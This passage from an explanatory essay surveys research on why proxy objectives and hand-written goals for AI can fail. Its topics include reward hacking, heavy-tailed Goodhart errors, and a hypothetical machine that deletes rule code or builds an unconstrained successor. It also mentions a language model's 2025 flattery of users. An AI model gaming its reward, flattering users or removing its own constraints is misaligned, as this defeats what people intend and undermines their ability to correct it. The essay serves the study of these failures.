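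The theorem does not apply to a complete objective, since a machine that maximized ln(*x*) + ln(*y*) would stop at (50, 50). It also does not apply to a machine too weak to push *x* past 86, which would leave people better off than before.

### Two repairs and what they require

One repair is to forbid any change to the omitted attributes. In the example, *y* stays at 60, the machine raises *x* to 40, and utility reaches 7.78, just short of the best possible 7.82. But somebody has to tell the machine what to leave alone, and the original problem was that nobody could list everything that matters. Penalties for changing the world in general don't require a list, but they can go wrong, as they did with the agent that took the sushi off the belt.

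The other repair is to keep updating the objective. At each update, people name the attributes where an extra unit of resource would help them most. At (40, 60) that is *x*, because one more unit of *x* adds about 1/40 to utility, while one more unit of *y* adds about 1/60. At (60, 40) it would be *y*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps rising if the machine changes the world slowly enough between updates.

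The proof also assumes that the machine lets people change its objective and never wastes resources. A wasteful machine might destroy a huge amount of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, and then people could guarantee that they lose nothing only by switching it off immediately. Speed also matters, as Wiener argued in 1960. A machine that moved 59 units between updates would go from (40, 60) to (99, 1) before anybody could react.

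Combining the repairs gives a much stronger result. The objective mentions only two attributes at a time, the one where a unit of resource would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and the machine leaves the rest alone. With regular updates, the world approaches the best state possible. So an incomplete objective can be good enough if people always know which attributes matter most, but this is hard for people who couldn't list what they cared about.

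### A complete list with the wrong weights

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy does harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that an objective could include every attribute but combine them too crudely, a case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell didn't consider.

Cross and colleagues prove that such an objective can fail too. In the example with 100 units, a machine that maximized 9 ln(*x*) + ln(*y*) would stop at (90, 10), where people are worse off than at the start. With weights of 99 and 1, it would stop at (99, 1).

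Some states are efficient, meaning that no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues show that, in general, some objective that rewards every attribute has its maximum at the efficient state people like least. Their example is a restaurant whose machine is scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The machine could still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals, but it wouldn't waste ingredients, because more of either attribute always raises its score.

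Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the related mistake of rewarding things that people want only as a means to something else. They construct a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to very poor results. If someone who needs money to buy food gives a machine a small reward for saving money, for instance, the machine might save everything and buy no food.

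Nor does it help much for the objective to be right nearly everywhere. Cross and colleagues imagine a machine that controls two railway switches:

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value in the machine's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The objective is right about three of the four outcomes, but the machine still causes the crash. In a more general version, the possible states form a continuous range. The designers can require the objective to match people's values as closely as they like, over any share of the states short of all of them. Some disastrous objective will still meet the requirement, because it can match people's values almost everywhere and give a very high score to a narrow range of states around the worst one.

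The proof shows that disastrous objectives exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues admit that the objective in their proof isn't very natural, since a mistake would have to fall on the worst state. They say that estimating the danger would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce. Until somebody knows that, they recommend limiting how hard a machine optimizes, for example with quantilizers.

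### Why a coin toss breaks a safe proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard. They ask whether a machine could ever raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, even slightly. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the average total rewards that a policy (a way of behaving) earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

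*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ raises one total and lowers the other.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply decides which rooms to clean, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because a higher proxy score never means a worse result for the owner. If the proxy counted only the attic, it would be hackable, because cleaning the attic would score higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more.

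Suppose the robot can also act at random. Even the harmless omission then becomes a problem:

| Plan | Proxy | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin and clean only the attic if it lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin toss scores higher but is worth less. Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens with nearly every proxy when the robot can choose from all stochastic policies, meaning those that may involve chance. The only exceptions are proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and the trivial case where either reward function scores every policy the same, so the two can't conflict.

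Suppose two reward functions, a proxy and the true reward, agree on the best and worst policies. Another policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best by the proxy, but 70% by the true reward. A lottery that follows the best policy half the time and the worst policy otherwise lies at 50% by both. Switching from the other policy to the lottery therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Ruling out every such lottery requires the two percentages to match for every policy, which means the two functions rank all policies the same way.

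The result changes if the robot has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues found that some safe and useful proxy always exists in that case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this finding by requiring that the list contain more than mixtures of the same two policies.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A coin toss that leaves the owner, on average, with half a clean room less makes a proxy hackable, just as a catastrophe would. The definition also counts behaviour that no machine is likely to discover, so hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the proxy's own best policy and a reference policy. A proxy repaired with human feedback can pass this test, so passing it is a more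 realistic aim than safety across all policies.

### How large are the errors?

A proxy with many small errors may be much safer than one with a few enormous ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error, and examines what happens to *V* as a machine raises the minimum score it accepts.

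The answer depends on the error's tail, or how quickly extreme values become rare. Wealth has a heavy tail, while human height has a light one because nobody is ten times as tall as average. In this invented example, the true value of a random plan follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Light-tailed errors follow the same curve. Heavy-tailed errors have a 1 in *k*² chance of being at least *k*, so one error in 100 is 10 or more.

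| Lowest score the machine accepts | Average true value, light-tailed errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 5 | About 0.2 |
| 20 | About 10 | About 0.1 |
| 100 | About 50 | About 0.02 |

With light-tailed errors, about half of a high score reflects true value, so more optimization keeps helping. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 10 almost always comes from a big error, because a true value of 10 has a probability below one in 10²². Selecting for higher scores then gives plans that are no better than random ones. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although they prove only that optimization achieves nothing.

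Their theorem matters for language models because developers usually penalize a model for straying from how it behaved before reward training. With heavy-tailed errors, that penalty may not be enough. Suppose a model behaves as before except in one answer out of every million, and that answer scores a billion. Its average score rises by about 1,000, although its behaviour has hardly changed.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, the programs that score answers during such training. One test used 30,000 random sequences of text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one result was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and an extreme error might lie outside it.

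Light-tailed errors aren't sufficient either, because the proof that optimization keeps helping also assumes that the errors are independent of the true value. Suppose only ordinary plans, those with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, and these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then go to ordinary plans, whose average true value is 0. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why, in an earlier experiment, optimizing too hard for small reward models made the results worse.

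In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both the goal and the errors have light tails, so the kinds of dependence they study presumably exclude cases like the one just described. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which further optimization does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly reports that optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but that further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

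### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures an objective by how many bits of information it contains about what people want. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so 20 bits can pick out one objective from about a million. The paper considers a machine that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the objective contains impractically many bits, whether designers write it by hand or train it on human judgements.

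They define an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of two cases. In the first, a robot acts at random, falls over and does little harm. In the second, a superintelligent robot skilfully maximizes a random score and might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

Much of the argument rests on the assumption that nearly all the outcomes a superintelligence could aim for are close to worthless, while the present world is much better. This is plausible if outcomes are arrangements of matter, since few of those contain people, but less obvious if training already steers a machine towards outcomes that resemble human life.

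Marklund and colleagues also prove that the same imperfect objective avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results if people limit the machine's capabilities by the right amount. The machine that raises *x* is an example, since it does good up to 50 and harm if it goes too far. Developers of a real system would have to find the equivalent of 50 without a table of true utilities.

The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score a machine's actions instead of their outcomes, as when developers train a machine to imitate people. But Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the appeal of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as cure cancer. A designer can reward a machine for finding a cure without knowing how to find one, but nobody can give the machine an example to imitate.

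## Do the failed examples show that every direct specification fails?

The theorems on incomplete objectives hold only under stated conditions. Readers of the failure stories often draw a broader lesson, that nobody could ever write down a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Critics have worked out what a superintelligence would do with many written goals, and each time the result was terrible.
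2. Therefore a superintelligence would do something terrible with any goal that people wrote down.

A few dozen failed examples don't show on their own that every possible goal would fail. To support that conclusion, one could treat the failures as a sample of all possible goals, look for a single cause behind them, or argue that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down.

### Twenty failures out of twenty

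Danaher makes the sampling argument briefly in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, where he writes that every moral rule "that we know of" has counterexamples that defeat it. He is more careful in his IEET commentary on Muehlhauser and Helm, which reconstructs their argument in two steps. The first is that even the best available moral theories have at least one disastrous implication if followed strictly. The second is that a superintelligence would follow them strictly, so it would probably bring the disaster about. Danaher adds that nobody can prove the first step for every theory, including those nobody has proposed yet. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore test a sample, made up of several kinds of utilitarianism and rule-based theories in general.

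Critics chose the failed examples rather than sampling goals at random, and they mostly chose short ones, which are easy to analyse and leave out the most. A critic who found a goal that worked would also have had no disaster to describe. Twenty failures in a random sample would be strong evidence that most goals are unsafe, because if half of all the goals people could write were safe, the chance that all 20 would fail is about one in a million. Twenty hand-picked failures of one-line goals are good evidence that another one-line goal would fail, but poor evidence about a document of 20,000 words.

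Nearly all of the 20 failures also depend on the assumption that the superintelligence is a maximizer nobody can stop. If a real superintelligence turned out to be something else, most of the examples would be much weaker evidence.

Some of the examples have few defenders. Nobody has proposed making paperclips for the good of humanity, and Hibbard withdrew his plan. Still, Tännsjö defends hedonism, Musk seriously proposed curiosity, and philosophers have refined some of the theories in Muehlhauser and Helm's sample for centuries. A hurried team might also use a short goal because it is easier to program.

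A counterexample refutes one wording of an objective, and another wording may be better. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1994. They also failed for some 2,000 years to find a method for dividing every angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. The failed attempts alone could not have shown which problem was solvable, but Wantzel's proof covered every possible method.

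### Does one cause explain the failures?

Many of the examples fail because a maximizer sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out. "Make us smile" leaves out happiness, and the hedonist's goal leaves out everything except pleasure. Other examples fail for different reasons. Hibbard's machine would make smileys because its recognizer had made a mistake, and Asimov's robot can't follow its rules because they require it to save both drowning people, which is impossible.

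For the explanation to cover every written goal, every written goal must also leave out something important. Yudkowsky thinks they all do, because there is always another omission to fix. In his burning-building story, from the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone who wishes for their mother to be outside the building has to add that the building must not explode, that the walls must not crumble until the building has no boundaries, and that a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire doesn't count. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a computer arithmetic by typing in one sum after another.

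The comparison only partly supports him. Typing in every sum of two numbers below 1,000 would take a million entries, and the program would still fail on 1,000 plus 1. But addition has a short general rule, and a programmer who knows it needs only a few lines of code. So endless patching is a sign that patching is the wrong method. Whether another method exists depends on whether human values have anything like such a rule.

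Combining goals doesn't guarantee success either. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, repeats an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that prohibitions would not help much against a strong enough machine. If a rule is outside the machine's goal, the machine will treat it as an obstacle, and could delete the code that contains the rule or build a new machine without it. If the rule is part of the goal, somebody has to define its terms. A programmer who defined "harm" as pain in the nervous system would give the machine much the same shortcuts as one who told it to maximize pleasure.

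### How strong does the machine have to be?

These arguments assume that the machine maximizes without limit and that nobody can stop it. Designers could try to remove the first assumption with limits on optimization, such as quantilizers. Brundage collects doubts about the second:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many separate parts. A project would have no single place to improve, so it couldn't plausibly race ahead of the rest of the world.
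- The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves.
- The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit a wall of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

These doubts date from 2014 and 2015, and Bengio has since become one of the best-known people warning about superintelligent machines, but the doubts still affect what the examples can show. If several machines of similar strength kept one another in check, people might survive and correct the damage from a bad goal in one of them. The examples would then show that an unstoppable maximizer is dangerous with almost any goal, which is as much a reason not to build one as to give up on writing goals.

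Danaher also warns, in the first part of his IEET commentary, that the intuitive appeal of thought experiments can lead people into sloppy reasoning. In the second part, he observes that philosophers tend to reject a theory if it gives the wrong answer in any possible case, however remote. People who predict doom similarly treat a goal as unsafe unless they can rule out disaster in every physically possible world. Engineers don't normally apply this standard. They keep a bridge open even though some conceivable event would destroy it.

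Danaher suggests critics could reply that a vastly powerful machine might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world. This reply works for a maximizer, but for any other machine we would need to know how often a bad case comes up, and we can't learn that from a thought experiment.

He also mentions an argument that developers would abandon an AI whose rules made it behave strangely. That would protect us only if the strange behaviour appeared while the AI was still weak enough to abandon.

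### Are human values too complicated to write down?

The philosopher William Frankena listed things people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty and friendship. According to *Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, nobody could encode that list in one page of Python code. The main support for this claim is that the list has more than one item, and many of the items seem to have no short definition that would separate valuable examples from worthless ones. The entry concedes that nobody can establish the claim for certain without first settling what makes anything valuable.

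Muehlhauser and Helm look for firmer support in psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers showed the command "walk" only to the half of a patient's brain that had lost its connection to the half that speaks. He got up and walked, and when they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. Other studies found that the smell of freshly baked bread affects people's moral judgements. The brain also seems to have at least two ways of calculating how much it values things, one that repeats whatever worked before and another that plans ahead.

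These findings show that people know their own values poorly, not that those values are complicated. If the smell of bread changes somebody's verdict, the natural explanation is that the smell distorted it, so the smell doesn't belong in the goal. Danaher also doubted that this evidence strengthened Muehlhauser and Helm's case. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that the planning route may contain something like a consistent utility function, which the cruder route hides. They also think that people's values might become simpler after reflection.

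The complexity of human values is a good argument against one-line goals, but it doesn't show that a very long text would fail. Tax law is complicated too, and governments write thousands of pages of it. Marklund and colleagues' theorem suggests that a text specifying human values would have to be impractically long, though only if their assumptions about the machine hold.

### Do staples count as paperclips?

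In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) sees a reason for hope in this complexity. Even "maximize paperclips" is vague about whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out the rest of its goal.

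That raises a puzzle, which Petersen traces to Hume. To improve its goal, a machine needs a standard to judge it by, but that standard then seems to have been its real goal all along. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning that the machine's goals and beliefs have to fit together and any of them can be questioned. People seem to revise their goals in a similar way. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has learned what is worth wanting.

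Petersen argues from coherence to ethics in stages. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so a machine that plans ahead will see no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. He thinks it would likewise see its designers as earlier stages of one continuing project, and would interpret its goal to fit theirs. People want paperclips to hold paper, so a machine told to make paperclips would make useful ones. It would also find no sharp line between its designers' goals and everybody else's, so it would try to reconcile them all, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

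He estimates that a superintelligence has about a 30% chance of becoming ethical automatically, because that would require several plausible claims to all be true. For comparison, six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about a 30% chance of all being true.

The step about the designers looks weakest. A machine could trace its goal back to them without adopting their goals, just as people can understand evolution and still use contraceptives. Petersen also exempts goals simple enough to need no interpretation, such as making paperclips of an exact alloy, shape and size, so his argument gives the least defense to the short, precise goals that critics attack. For longer and vaguer goals, it gives some reason to doubt, as Loosemore also did, that a machine would apply the words mechanically, but somebody would have to build a machine that reasons this way.

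### What would ants ask for?

Careful wording may not be enough, even for a machine that follows its instructions faithfully. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants could somehow direct human beings. He focuses on the difficulty that ants can't conceive of most of what people can do, and mostly sets aside the problem of humans taking instructions too literally.

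| What the ants ask for | What the humans do |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks that ants understand | Build bridges and kill anteaters but never study disease, so colonies die out |
| Enjoy killing anteaters | Farm anteaters and drop them beside ant colonies in order to kill them |
| Give information but take no action | Report where food is, but find no way to explain infection |
| Act only in ways that ants can recognize | Turn infected ants away from the colony, but never use an antifungal |
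| Leave the ant hill exactly as it is | Expand through the galaxy to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Do what ants would want if they understood | Set up a council, which decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light |

Once somebody has described the paperclip maximizer, we can see why it would use up the Earth, and we can at least try to forbid it. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms, because they couldn't understand the idea of one even while standing next to it. Rewording the instruction wouldn't help, since the ants have no words for such a farm.

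However, most of these stories don't end with humans harming the ants. The fungus kills colonies that it would have killed anyway, and the ants only miss out on help. Only the farms leave them worse off than they would have been without humans. Conitzer therefore has a strong case that no instruction in ant terms would bring the ants everything people could do for them, but a weaker case that every such instruction would be disastrous, because a narrow one might only be disappointing. He allows that we might settle for a disappointing outcome.

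The argument also depends on the gap between a superintelligence and people being as wide as the one between people and ants. Humans can learn ideas their ancestors lacked, such as infection, so we might be able to follow a superintelligence's explanations with enough time and help. Conitzer thinks we would struggle to be confident of this. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can understand, since a century of work has not given us a good intuitive grasp of it.

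The same kind of counterexample also works against indirect proposals, such as the council in the last row of the table, because there may be no fact about what an ant would want if it understood physics.

### What the critics concluded

The critics mostly did not say that no written goal could work. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Bostrom wrote that explicitly coding a complete representation of human goals "appears to be hopelessly out of reach". But the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 20* shows that writing values by hand is only one of several methods Bostrom considers. Others include rewarding a machine for good behaviour and breeding digital agents until some have desirable values. Bostrom thought that hand-written goals might still suit a machine with a limited task, whose goal restricted what it tried to influence.

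Muehlhauser and Helm write that their examples do not rule out every design that judges actions by their consequences. They object to the goals that people have written so far, but they are also wary of machines that learn ethics from examples, and they conclude that a goal has to be explicit to be safe. They admit that their preferred goal, based on people's idealized desires, leaves hard questions open, including whose values to use and whether any computer could do the calculation.

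Conitzer denies that the problem is hopeless. Computer scientists often face problems they don't expect to solve exactly in a reasonable time, so they look for methods that work well enough. He thinks people might do the same here, perhaps with help from less advanced AI or after a long period of reflection.

### Rules written for a reader

Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Helm were writing before companies began to shape language models with long documents in plain English. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI maintains and occasionally revises a Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. Both are direct specifications in the sense that people wrote down how the machine should behave. But no programmer has to turn "honest" or "harm" into code, the step Bostrom thought hopeless. The model has already learned fairly well how people use such words,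 and the developers train it to apply them.

Neither company treats its document as one quantity to maximize. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and it wants Claude to weigh most considerations together. It also sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. These limit Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote, so Claude must never help with a biological attack but need not do whatever it takes to prevent one. Such a rule gives a machine no reason to take charge of people, as the humanoids do in "With Folded Hands". Claude can also obey all the prohibitions at once by declining to act, whereas Asimov's robot breaks the First Law whichever swimmer it saves.

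OpenAI's Model Spec has the model follow a ranked chain of instructions from the company, developers and users. The model may consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets those instructions, but it should not act solely to benefit humanity unless an applicable instruction tells it to. This rules out the most natural one-line goal, benefiting humanity, as one for the model to pursue by itself.

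Documents like these don't directly inherit the failures of one-line goals, but they have their own weaknesses. A model's behaviour depends on its training as well as on the text. The Model Spec already told models not to flatter users when OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter them, so better wording would not have prevented it. The documents' effect also depends on how a model interprets them. Anthropic also expects parts of its constitution to look wrong in retrospect.

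Nobody has been able to test either document on a machine far more capable than people. If developers trained such a machine to maximize a score for how closely its behaviour matched the text, the score would be another proxy. Conitzer's problem would remain even if the scoring were perfect, because 20,000 words can't mention an option that no human has thought of.
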